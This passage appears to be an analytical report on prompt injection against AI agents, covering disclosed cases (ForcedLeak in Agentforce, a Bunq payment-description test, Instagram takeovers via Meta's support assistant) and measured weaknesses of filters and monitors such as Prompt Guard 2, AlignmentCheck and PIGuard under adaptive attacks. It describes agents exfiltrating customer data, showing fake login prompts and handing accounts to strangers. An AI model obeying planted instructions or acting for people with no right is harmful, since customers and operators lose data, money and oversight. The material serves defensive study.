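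A filter kept the main chat to shopping topics, but the app's ordinary search field had weaker checks. Rein says it used that gap, together with outside content that the assistant retrieved, to obtain internal instructions and details of the tools, and finally to run its own code on the systems behind the assistant. If it did run code there, this may be the most serious of the five results, because an attacker with that access may get past the limits that a refund tool, for example, places on an agent. In any case, an operator who filters only the chat box may have overlooked another route to the same model, such as a search field.

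Rein reported the flaws on 13 March 2026, the day after finding them, and said the retailer still had not fixed them on 16 July. It withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, which makes its claims hard for others to check. Rein says that during the demonstration it changed no production systems and saw no user data beyond its own session. Rein, a security company, also intended from the start to show that products which inspect only the text entering and leaving a model are insufficient, although Sharbat had made much the same point about a different system a year earlier.

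### Text left for someone else to open

A stranger can also attack without having a conversation. Many companies store text that the public submits through contact forms, support tickets or payment notes. The text may sit unused for days until an employee or another customer asks an agent a routine question, and the agent retrieves it along with the other information it uses to answer.

The agent now works with the permissions of the person who asked. A login check does not help, because that person is entitled to see the data. The attacker uses a legitimate user's access without stealing a password or needing to be online at the time.

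Noma Security found a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. A stranger could hide instructions in a public form on which potential customers leave their details for a company's sales team. The agent could read the company's customer records on behalf of employees. The Hacker News (2025) reports that when an employee asked about a new enquiry, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the hidden instructions, and sent customer data to a server outside the company. The data in the demonstration included email addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

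The theft also depended on an administrative mistake. Salesforce allowed data to go only to approved domains, but one of them had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes Noma as saying the theft would have been impossible without a way around that restriction. The flaw still received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

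Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the domain, and on 8 September it began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, the company described this as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The fix blocks one way for data to leave, but it doesn't stop an agent from following instructions in a form, and an agent could still do damage inside the company, for example by changing a record.

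Noma also advised companies to search their existing enquiries for suspicious entries, since planted text can stay in a database long after it is submitted. Noma sells security for AI agents and had recently raised $100 million, so it had reason to stress the danger. But other researchers have found similar problems. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw his team had found in a Microsoft product, and predicted more of them. CSO Online (2026) reported in April that Capsule Security had found new injection flaws in Agentforce and Copilot Studio, again involving forms.

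The unwitting user was an employee in ForcedLeak, but a customer in a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes the test, which was run by the authors' company, Blue41. The entry point was the description on a €0.02 bank transfer. The assistant could read the customer's transactions and account details, and it displayed its answers in the bank's own app.

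In the demonstration, the customer asked to see recent transactions, and the assistant showed a fake request to log in again. Such a message can mention real payments and appears where customers expect to hear from their bank, so it would be more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. The assistant did not need to move any money, so taking the refund tool away from the retailer's agent would not prevent this kind of harm.

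Bunq already had filters. A crude injection triggered them, but a more careful one looked like ordinary payment data when the filter examined it in isolation. Vissers and Van hamme list remedies they discussed with the bank, including withholding payment descriptions that the assistant does not need and restricting the links it can show. They do not specify which ones Bunq adopted, but say that they and the bank confirmed together that the changes solved the problem. They reported no attack on customers. Blue41 sells software that monitors how agents behave, and it promotes that approach in another version of its case study, which refers to Bunq only as "a leading European bank".

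Support tickets and public forums carry the same risk. SecurityWeek describes a demonstration by Zenity in which a planted ticket made a programmer's AI assistant collect passwords and other credentials and send them to an attacker. Zenity found hundreds of systems that automatically turn incoming email into tickets, so the attacker might not need an account. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire give the example of a forum comment about a discount code that did not exist. The company's software added the comment to the support agent's knowledge base, and the agent quoted it to customers as if it were official. A retailer could reduce that risk by keeping customers' comments out of the knowledge base that holds its policies.

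### An attack that reached real customers

All five disclosures come from researchers, and none identifies a customer who lost money or data to a criminal. Members of the public were harmed in 2026, when attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta had introduced the assistant in March to help users with account problems, and the attacks were under way by the weekend of 30 and 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions spread on Telegram, and that the assistant would add a new email address to someone else's account as part of a password reset.

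The attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the inactive Obama White House account and the account of the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. The beauty retailer Sephora and the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong also temporarily lost control of their accounts, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026). People on Telegram advertised stolen account names for sale.

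It is less clear how long the attacks went on. Malwarebytes says attackers had been using the method for months before Meta released an emergency patch that weekend. On Monday, a Meta spokesperson said the company had fixed the problem. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access on Tuesday and that people in the same Telegram channels said the method still worked.

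The attackers seem mostly to have asked for what they wanted, so whether this counts as prompt injection depends on how strictly one uses the term. It is clearly a case of a confused deputy, because the assistant had the power to change who controlled an account and used it for people who had no right to that account. The attackers reportedly acknowledged that the method largely failed against accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Paganini, in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, concludes that even a code sent by text message, a comparatively weak second factor, would probably have prevented the takeovers.

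## What does Meta's PurpleLlama filtering check?

How much a filter catches depends on what its makers trained it to detect. Bunq's filters, for instance, missed an injection that resembled ordinary payment data. Meta offers free filters for AI agents and has published what each one is meant to detect, so an operator can predict which attacks on its agent the filters are likely to miss.

OpenI's *Purple Llama*, a copy of Meta's 2024 introduction, describes PurpleLlama as an "umbrella project" for tools and tests that help people build with open AI models. LlamaFirewall is a framework within that project. An operator installs it around an agent to run several filters, which Meta calls scanners, at different points. Of the three main scanners, Prompt Guard 2 looks for attacks in text the agent is about to read, AlignmentCheck looks for signs that the agent has departed from its task, and CodeShield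 looks for security flaws in code the agent writes.

Meta launched PurpleLlama in December 2023 mainly to address risks other than prompt injection. It included tests of whether models write insecure code or help attackers, and Llama Guard, a model that labels toxic content. Willison, in *Purple Llama*, complained that the launch material mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. He guessed that Meta, like everyone else, did not know how to fix it. Meta still updates Llama Guard, but a false refund claim contains no toxic content for the model to label.

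Meta announced LlamaFirewall and Prompt Guard 2 on 29 April 2025 in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025), and there is little sign of a major release since. In August 2026, Meta's developer page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still presented that version as the new one. The PyPI download page *LlamaFirewall* listed version 1.0.3 in May 2026. Meta's newer products are called Muse, and Sheasha (2026) gives the company's account of that agent's safety in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*. Operators can keep using LlamaFirewall because it also works with other companies' models. But a classifier trained on attacks known in early 2025 has presumably not seen later ones.

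### Where each scanner sits in the agent's cycle

Suppose LlamaFirewall guards the retailer's agent, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. Prompt Guard 2 can check the text of the customer's message, the receipt and any web page the agent opens, before the model reads it. In the example in Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, LlamaFirewall drops a flagged web page, so its text never enters the context window. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the attack, the model reads the page and begins to plan its next step. AlignmentCheck compares that plan with the user's request and halts the agent if the two have diverged, ideally before the agent has sent anything out.

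CodeShield doesn't apply to the retailer's agent, which makes tool calls but writes no code. It matters more for programming assistants, which can copy an insecure database query from a popular web post even without an attacker. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that in Meta's test, 96% of the code CodeShield flagged was insecure, and CodeShield found 79% of the insecure samples.

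The operator decides which scanners to run and on which text. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* assigns scanners to roles in the conversation, such as the user or the assistant, and its first example turns on Prompt Guard for the user's messages only. A retailer that copied only this example would check customers' messages but not the product pages its tools return.

None of the three scanners enforces fixed rules on tool calls, such as a £50 limit on refunds or a check that the order belongs to the logged-in account. Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, which draws on an interview with Meta security engineer Sahana Chennabasappa, lists unsafe tool use among the risks the framework might cover in future. For now, the operator has to build such rules into the tools.

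### What Prompt Guard 2 labels as malicious

Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that labels text "benign" or "malicious" according to a score, without giving an explanation. The main version has 86 million parameters, compared with billions in the model behind a typical agent, so it is practical to run on every message.

The filter's model card (its technical description), which is on the same page as Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), defines text as malicious if it "explicitly attempts to override prior instructions", even if the attempt is harmless or unlikely to work. A tutorial that quotes a well-known attack phrase may therefore trigger the filter, while a polite request for a refund the customer isn't owed will probably pass.

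The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped the label because its objective was "too broad to be useful". A harmless kettle manual could easily have triggered it. The narrower definition is easier to apply, but it covers only part of what security specialists mean by prompt injection. It excludes, for example, a supplier's document that adds an unwanted step to the agent's task without telling the agent to disregard anything.

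Meta's descriptions of the filter vary. The model card describes it as a detector of both prompt injections and jailbreaks, while Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* mentions only direct prompt injection. The research paper *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "universal jailbreak detector". An operator should probably rely on the model card's definition of "malicious", since that is the label the software returns.

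### Meta's results for Prompt Guard 2

Meta tested the classifier on a private collection of direct jailbreaks and harmless text, drawn from datasets not used in training. At a threshold where it flagged 1% of the harmless English texts, it caught 97.5% of the attacks. The first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% at the same false positive rate.

The older model did poorly despite scoring well on another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It was 0.987 for the first version and 0.998 for the second. But the first version gave a few harmless texts very high scores, so a threshold high enough to let nearly all harmless text through also let through most attacks. Meta credits the improvement to a training change that penalised extreme predictions on harmless examples, which made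 the model less likely to fit those examples too closely.

A smaller version, with 22 million parameters, caught 88.7% of the attacks. It took 19 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, while the main version took 92 milliseconds. The smaller version performs noticeably worse outside English, so a shop with customers in several countries would need the main version.

These figures are for jailbreaks, which are typed directly. Meta's other test is closer to indirect injection. It uses *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment in which an agent works on ordinary tasks while an attacker tries to divert it. Meta found that Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks at a setting that reduced the agent's *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks it completes, by 3%. The first version prevented 67.6%, and three filters from other developers prevented between 12.9% and 22.2%.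 Comparing the filters at the same loss of utility is fairer, but Meta ran the test and had an interest in the result.

The Daily Pac reports that the same filter reduced attack success on the same benchmark from 17.6% to 7.5%, a reduction of 57% rather than 81%. The difference is probably due to a different threshold. An 81.2% reduction from 17.6% would leave 3.3%, which is the rate that *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports for the comparison with other filters. The 7.5% result came with "minimal loss" of utility. An operator who wants the larger reduction probably has to accept more blocked work.

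### A long document in 512-token segments

Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, less than a page of ordinary text. Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. A short receipt fits in one segment, but a 25,000-token PDF, such as a long product manual, needs 49. If any segment triggers the filter, the operator has to treat the whole file as suspect.

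If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, the chance that all 49 segments of a harmless manual pass is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%. The filter would flag about 39% of such manuals.

In practice the errors won't be independent, because segments of one manual share an author and a style. False alarms probably cluster in certain files, which would bring the share of flagged manuals below 39%. But the 1% rate comes from Meta's private test set and may be too low for manuals. A manual full of warnings and commands may look more like an attack than the harmless texts in that set.

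To limit false alarms to 1% of whole manuals, again assuming independence, the retailer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per segment, or one in 4,900. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would make the filter miss more attacks. The model card gives recall only at the 1% rate, so the retailer would have to measure the drop in recall itself. Recall can be very low at a strict setting even when the AUC is close to 1, as happened with the first Prompt Guard.

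The retailer can relieve this pressure without moving the threshold. If it scans manuals once, when staff load them into the knowledge base, an employee can read the flagged segment and clear a false alarm in a few minutes. False alarms are harder to handle when scanning happens during a conversation. With OpenAI's default settings, a search can return ten passages of 800 tokens, and each passage needs two segments. On the same assumptions, about 18% of such searches would produce at least one false alarm, though the software could drop only the flagged passage and leave the agent the other nine.

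Short receipts pose a different problem if attacks are rare, because most flags would then be false alarms. If one receipt in 1,000 contained an attack of the kind the filter recognises, the filter would very probably catch it, but would also flag about ten harmless receipts. Only about one flag in eleven would be correct, so a retailer that automatically rejected every flagged receipt would mostly turn away honest customers.

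### AlignmentCheck and the combined result

AlignmentCheck is a large language model prompted with a few worked examples. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, it monitors the whole record of the agent's work and compares the agent's actions with the user's stated objective. It can therefore detect the effect of an instruction that looks harmless on its own, provided the agent then does something the user never asked for. In the Bunq demonstration, such a check might have detected that the user asked to see recent transactions but was asked to log in again.

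Meta used its Llama 4 Maverick model for AlignmentCheck. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks on a proprietary dataset and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, with agents based on ten different models, it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9% by itself and to 1.75% with Prompt Guard 2. Chennabasappa and colleagues obtained the 1.75% figure without CodeShield, although Vaughan (2026) credits it to all three scanners in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*.

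If the two scanners' misses had been unrelated, the combination would have let through about 1.2% of attacks. The reported figure is 1.75%, so attacks that get past one scanner seem somewhat more likely than average to get past the other. The second scanner still clearly helps. Vaughan notes that the attacks in this test did not adapt to the defence.

The filters also reduced the agents' utility. Vaughan reports that it fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, which means the agents lost about a tenth of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. A comparable loss at the retailer would send staff one in ten of the customers whose problems the agent could have solved. The agents failed more than half of their tasks even without the filters, which shows the age of the test. Meta's result doesn't show whether the filters would interrupt a more capable agent more or less often.

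AlignmentCheck is harder to run than Prompt Guard 2. Meta's instructions require a key for Together, an outside service that hosts AI models, so a retailer following them would send its customers' conversations to another company. The check is also slower. Vaughan, writing about programming assistants, recommends running it after a tool call and treating its findings as warnings. A programmer can often undo a bad edit, but a retailer can't recall an email and may have difficulty recovering a refund, so it would need the result before the tool runs.

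Vaughan also warns that AlignmentCheck has little to examine when the agent's model writes out little of its reasoning, but Meta lists the scanner's ability to work with "opaque or black-box models" as a strength. Both can be true because the scanner can still check the agent's tool calls and replies, though it would have less evidence and might detect a problem later.

### Coverage of PDFs, web pages and chat

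Meta's table of risks pairs each kind of attack with the scanners meant to catch it. Applied to the retailer's three channels, and combined with what each scanner reads, it gives roughly this picture:

| Channel | Prompt Guard 2 | AlignmentCheck | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded PDF | Scans extracted text, in segments | Can notice that the agent has left the customer's task | Words in page images; false alarms in long files |
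| Web page | Scans the text that the tool returns | Can notice that the agent has left the customer's task | Instructions that fit the customer's task |
| Chat | Scans each message | Has little to compare when the user is the attacker | False claims and requests for things the user isn't entitled to |

With PDFs, the scanner has to receive the same text as the model. If the retailer sends a receipt to Anthropic or OpenAI and the vendor extracts the text, a scanner on the retailer's side doesn't receive that text. The retailer could extract the text itself, but Liu and Ming found that different programs can recover different words from one file, so the scanner might approve one version while the model receives another. Both vendors also give the model images of the pages. Prompt Guard 2 can't read images, so an operator would have to run OCR first and scan the output. The Daily Pac lists protection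 for agents that process images or audio among Meta's plans for future work.

Web pages are simpler in this respect if the retailer's own tool fetches and converts them, because the scanner and the model can then receive the same text. In one of Meta's examples, a travel website's response presents handing over a customer's documents as a normal part of booking a trip. The response doesn't tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions, and Meta relies on AlignmentCheck alone to catch it. A retailer that ran only Prompt Guard 2, perhaps to save money, would have no scanner designed for that case.

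Chat messages are usually short enough for one segment, but false alarms still add up over a conversation. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, about 10% of harmless ten-message conversations would trigger it at least once. For direct attacks, Meta's table lists Prompt Guard 2 and a scanner that searches for fixed text patterns, but not AlignmentCheck.

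### When the user is the attacker

That omission makes sense because AlignmentCheck uses the user's goal as its standard. That standard suits AgentDojo, where a third party tries to divert an agent from the user's task, but in the retailer's chat window the user may be the attacker.

If a visitor falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken and the agent issues a refund, AlignmentCheck should find no divergence, because the user asked for a refund and got one. A customer who adds an instruction to a receipt before uploading it could get the same result, since the agent's action would still match the request in the chat. In the Instagram takeovers, the attackers seem mostly to have asked Meta's assistant to do what they wanted, and it did. Meta's documentation reports no test of AlignmentCheck against a dishonest user, so this is an inference, though a fairly direct one, from how the scanner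 works.

A check against the operator's policy might work better. Meta's table mentions "policy" alongside the user's goal, and LlamaFirewall lets operators write their own scanners as prompts for a language model. The retailer could write one to check whether each refund complies with its rules. This might catch an agent that a visitor had persuaded to ignore the 30-day limit. It would not expose the lie about the kettle, because the scanner would have only the visitor's account of it. The order's age is in the shop's database, where ordinary software can check it more reliably than a language model can.

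*Cybersecurity for Agents* describes the standard for the check as the objective stated in the user's initial prompt, but honest customers can have good reasons to change their objective, such as when they begin by asking about a delivery and end by requesting a refund. If the scanner holds customers to their first message, it will interrupt some of them unnecessarily. If it instead accepts each new message as a new goal, a dishonest user can set the standard that the agent has to meet.

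AlignmentCheck would be more useful when an honest customer asks about a kettle and the agent opens a poisoned product page. If the agent then tried to email someone else's order details, the scanner could find a clear difference between that action and the customer's request.

### Limits that Meta states

In the model card for Prompt Guard 2, Meta warns that attackers may develop methods specifically to get past the model, and that some attacks depend heavily on the application. For these application-specific attacks, Meta recommends further training on the operator's own data. The retailer has plenty of harmless receipts and chats to train on, but a small shop is unlikely to have many examples of attacks.

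Chennabasappa and colleagues describe AlignmentCheck as "still experimental" and the framework as a "final layer of defense", which implies that operators should put other layers in front of it. They also report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, which is some evidence that the software is fast and stable enough for real services, though production use is a poor measure of how many attacks get through. Meta's *Llama Protections* advises combining its tools with others because there is "no one-size-fits-all guardrail detection to prevent all risks".

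Six months after releasing LlamaFirewall, Meta still called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" in the post that proposed its rule of thumb for agents (passage reproduced in mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). The rule is meant to apply until research makes it possible to "reliably detect and refuse prompt injection" (quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). Meta evidently did not think its own scanners could do this yet, so running LlamaFirewall would not by itself exempt the retailer's agent from needing human approval.

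## Why do filters still miss injections?

Meta tested LlamaFirewall against attacks that did not adapt to the defence, and measured Prompt Guard 2's recall on a private test set. Outside researchers have since tested Prompt Guard 2 and several competing filters under harder conditions, and mostly found much worse results. Their work suggests three causes. An attack may not resemble anything in the filter's training data. An attacker may keep changing the text until it gets through the filter. Or the text may read like ordinary business writing and be malicious only because of where it appears and what the agent can do.

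The causes of missed injections overlap, but they call for different remedies. A vendor can collect more examples of unfamiliar attacks, but this won't help if the malicious sentence could just as well appear in a legitimate document.

### Attacks unlike the training data

A filter such as Prompt Guard 2 learns from texts that people have labelled harmless or malicious. Developers usually combine several public datasets, train on most of the texts and test on the rest, so the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts. Suppose every harmless text is an office email and every attack comes from a game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. A filter could classify nearly all the test texts correctly by recognising which dataset each came from, while learning very little about attacks.

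In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much this can inflate a filter's score. The study combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. Six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal states of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and they reached an AUC of 0.996 with the usual kind of test. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

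That drop means the chance of scoring a random harmless text above a random attack rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on one dataset and 25 on another. Among classifiers built on three other models, the AUC fell by about 0.08 for one and by more than 0.15 for the other two. For one set of attacks hidden in tool results, the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9%, while one built on a smaller Qwen model caught none. An operator can't tell from an average score how well a classifier will work on its own documents.

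It is less certain that filters fail because they recognise datasets. A classifier could tell which dataset a text came from with 97% accuracy, so filters could have used this as a shortcut. But when Fomin removed the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts, the AUC hardly changed, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for helping a classifier cope with unfamiliar data also failed to close the gap.

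Fomin ran two of Meta's filters on the same collection. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of the indirect injections and Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%. A third system, a general language model asked to judge each text, caught 7.1%, which is the low end of the study's headline range of 7% to 37%. Prompt Guard 2 also caught all of the attempts to extract a password and 48.5% of the jailbreaks.

These figures are somewhat unfair to Meta. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.4% of the harmless texts, and it would have caught more attacks at the 1% false-positive rate that Meta used in its own test. Meta also trained it to label only explicit attempts to override instructions, so it may have passed some of these injections by design. Llama Guard is meant to detect harmful content, and it caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests. Still, an operator who installs Prompt Guard 2 to protect an agent that reads documents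 wants it to catch indirect injections, including any that Meta's label excludes.

Fomin gives no detection rate for either Meta filter on attacks delivered through tools, because neither accepts the structured tool descriptions in these test cases. The filters could still be tested on plain text. LlamaFirewall can send Prompt Guard 2 the text that a tool returns, and Fomin tested two other filters by converting whole conversations to plain text. The study doesn't show how well Meta's filters would detect tool-use attacks in that form.

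On a smaller sample, the language model used as a judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four prompts it was given. With the prompt that gave the 93% rate, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, which would make it useless for a shop that answers customers by email.

A filter that catches most injections in one type of document can miss nearly all of them in another. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested ten filters, not including Prompt Guard, on injections hidden in emails and in tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the injections in emails but 2% of those in tables, and the second version of Protect AI's filter fell from 58% to 4%. PIGuard, a free classifier built to detect injections, caught 96% in emails and 94% in tables, and Mozilla.ai judged it the only filter that performed consistently well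 on both.

PIGuard also raised many false alarms. In the email test, it caught about 10,800 of 11,250 attacks, and 79% of its flags were correct. This implies that it also flagged about 2,900 of the 11,248 harmless texts, or roughly 26%. The same calculation gives about 6% for Sentinel. Three other filters caught virtually every attack but flagged more than half of the harmless texts.

Even PIGuard's recall is hard to interpret, because the attacks were in emails and tables while the harmless texts were ordinary prompts from a separate collection. A filter that flagged any text laid out as a table would have scored well without recognising any injections, which is the kind of shortcut Fomin warns about. To rule this out, a tester would need harmless tables too.

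Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* lists a recall of 97% for the filter on texts from Gandalf, a password game. On a set of injections published by the company deepset, the filter's F1 score was only 0.24. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. If the filter raised no false alarms on that set, its score corresponds to a recall of about 13%. Fomin's results also show the filter doing best on password games. A retailer's receipts and product pages resemble neither test set, so the retailer would have to measure recall on its own material.

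### Attackers who change the attack

Better training data could reduce these failures if attacks stayed the same, but attackers can try a different message when one is blocked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that developers of defences for language models have neglected a lesson from image recognition. Researchers in that field regularly published defences that did well against known attacks, and others soon broke them with variants of simple methods.

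Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, four of which were filters. They used four kinds of attacker: a method based on the model's internal calculations, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an automated search that repeatedly revised its attempts, and people, over 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

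The automated search succeeded in more than 90% of cases against Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and Google's commercial filter Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. Combining several filters did not stop it. Other kinds of defence did no better. Two methods that rely on extra instructions to the model had allowed as few as 1% of the fixed attacks to succeed, but the automated search succeeded against them in more than 95% of cases. For a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search.

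These rates are the share of cases in which a long search eventually found an injection that worked, so they do not mean that nine in ten hostile messages would get past Prompt Guard. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take.

The automated search against the filters also had the advantage of receiving the detector's confidence score after each attempt, along with whether the text had been flagged. A stranger using the retailer's chat would not normally see the score, though a standard refusal might reveal that the text was flagged. People in the competition had less information but still produced 123 successful injections against the filters under the strictest setting. On a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human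 participants in 100%. But a case counted as a human success if any one participant succeeded, so the 100% can't be used to estimate what a single visitor would achieve.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a more limited attacker, which did not know which defence was in place and saw only whether each attempt had worked. The study extended AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Meta used for its own tests, so that a language model could revise each injection over six rounds. It tested ten defences with agents based on five models.

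PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo tasks, whichever model ran the agent. The table shows the results for adaptive attacks and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Model running the agent | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, PIGuard | Adaptive attack success, no filter | Adaptive attack success, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 43.9% | 52.4% | 28.0% |
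| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 45.6% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 47.4% | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 33.3% | 34.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

The most striking result, the rise from 0% to 28%, comes from GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the five models. On the other four, the rate with PIGuard was between 0.8% and 10.5%. PIGuard lowered the adaptive success rate on every model. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and advise against reading much into small differences, so the reduction on Claude Haiku 4.5 may be due to chance, but those on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are too large to dismiss.

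Agents with PIGuard also completed far fewer of their tasks. The filter removes sentences it classifies as malicious from the text that tools return, and it evidently removed many that the agent needed. With DeepSeek, the completion rate fell from 80% to 5% for travel tasks but did not fall for banking tasks. Removing so much text may account for some of PIGuard's apparent protection, since an agent can't be misled by text it never receives.

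Prompt Guard, by contrast, interfered little with the agents' useful work but gave them little protection. On GPT-4o-mini it reduced the success rate of the *fixed* attacks from 58.6% to 54.2%, far less than the reduction of at least 57% that Meta obtained on the same benchmark. Ma and colleagues had the filter score each sentence separately, whereas Meta designed it for segments of up to 512 tokens, and a single sentence may contain too few clues. The two teams also used different models and probably different thresholds. It isn't clear how much each difference matters, but an operator shouldn't expect to reproduce Meta's result just by installing the filter.

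The two studies of adaptive attacks gave quite different results for PIGuard, 71% and at most 28%. The larger search and the choice of models and test cases seem more likely to explain the gap than access to the filter's confidence score, because Ma and colleagues found that giving their attacker the defence's scores and flags was not particularly helpful. If so, keeping the filter's score secret helps the retailer less than it might hope.

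An attacker needs to know when an attempt has worked, which is easy in chat but much harder after planting a sentence in a supplier's manual. Filters should therefore work somewhat better on manuals than on chat, at least against attackers who can't practise on a copy of the agent.

A vendor can respond by training its filter on the new attacks. Ma and colleagues consider this worthwhile, but point out that the attacker can then run the same process against the improved filter. They doubt that any defence that only inspects content can win, because the attacker always makes the last move. This is slightly exaggerated, since a vendor can also update its filter after an attack. But the attacker needs only one version that works, and the retailer might lose a month's refunds before an update arrives.

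Neither study included AlignmentCheck, the Meta scanner that compares an agent's actions with the user's request. *Agent-as-a-Proxy* (2026) has since tested indirect injections against monitoring models, including AlignmentCheck. Meta reported that 2.9% of attacks succeeded despite AlignmentCheck, but its test included no attackers who targeted the scanner itself, so operators who expect such attackers can't rely on that figure.

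Using a language model as the filter adds another weakness. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that such a classifier reads the retrieved text, so an injection in that text could manipulate the classifier too. A small classifier like Prompt Guard 2 only produces a score, so an injection can't make it follow instructions. Mozilla.ai suggests that this is probably why all the injection detectors it tested were of this simpler kind. But these classifiers are less able than a language model to work out what a sentence would lead the agent to do, and attackers can still find text that they misjudge.

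### Instructions that look like ordinary business text

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, many of the injections that got past the filters were neither obviously harmful nor clearly meant to override the user. They concluded that a filter could not flag such text, especially out of context, without also flagging harmless text much more often.

Filters miss some injections because the same sentence can be legitimate or malicious. Suppose the retailer's kettle manual says that a kettle with a certain fault qualifies for a refund after the usual 30 days. If the retailer agreed to this with the manufacturer, the agent should tell customers about it. If someone added the sentence without permission, it is an attack that could cost the retailer money every time a customer asks. The manual doesn't record whether there was an agreement, so a filter that checks only the text has to give the sentence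 the same label in both cases. That label will be wrong in one of them, however much data the filter was trained on.

Ma and colleagues give an example from banking in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill that an attacker has altered to send the money to the wrong account. The filter PIGuard removed a blunt version of the planted instruction but let through a version that read like the rest of the bill, and the agent paid the attacker. Paying bills was the agent's job, and bills normally include payment details.

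They also sorted their test tasks by how much the user left to the content the agent would read. In some tasks, the user specified the action and its details, or asked only for information. In others, the user chose the action but left details such as the amount or recipient to a document. In the most open tasks, the user asked the agent to do whatever a document required. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases, 31.1% of those with missing details, and 54.2% of the most open ones.

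The last figure represents only 13 successes in 24 cases. An earlier version of the study counted 42 cases in that group and gave a rate of 64%. In a larger set of tasks, which included shopping, the pattern was less regular. When Gemini ran the agent without a defence, adaptive attacks succeeded in 23.6% of fully specified cases, 65.5% of cases with missing details and 52.6% of the most open tasks. The evidence that precise requests are safer is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that letting the agent choose the action is riskier than letting it fill in the details is weaker.

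Customers rarely make precise requests. One might type "please refund £30 for order 1234", but many will upload a receipt and ask for their money back so that they don't have to copy out the details. Someone who has received a recall notice may forward it and ask the shop to sort it out, leaving the agent to find the appropriate action in the notice. The shop can make the same mistake in its standing instructions by telling the agent to follow the returns procedure in each product's manual, which lets every manufacturer help decide when the shop pays refunds.

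In the shopping tasks with GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 40.6% of cases without a filter, 24.4% with Prompt Guard and 13.3% with PIGuard. Both filters reduced successful attacks, but a retailer would hardly accept a 13% failure rate for a tool that pays out money. The tests also assumed an honest user and a hostile document, so they covered threats like a poisoned manual or recall notice, but not a customer who alters a receipt before uploading it. An altered date or price may contain no instruction for an injection filter to detect.

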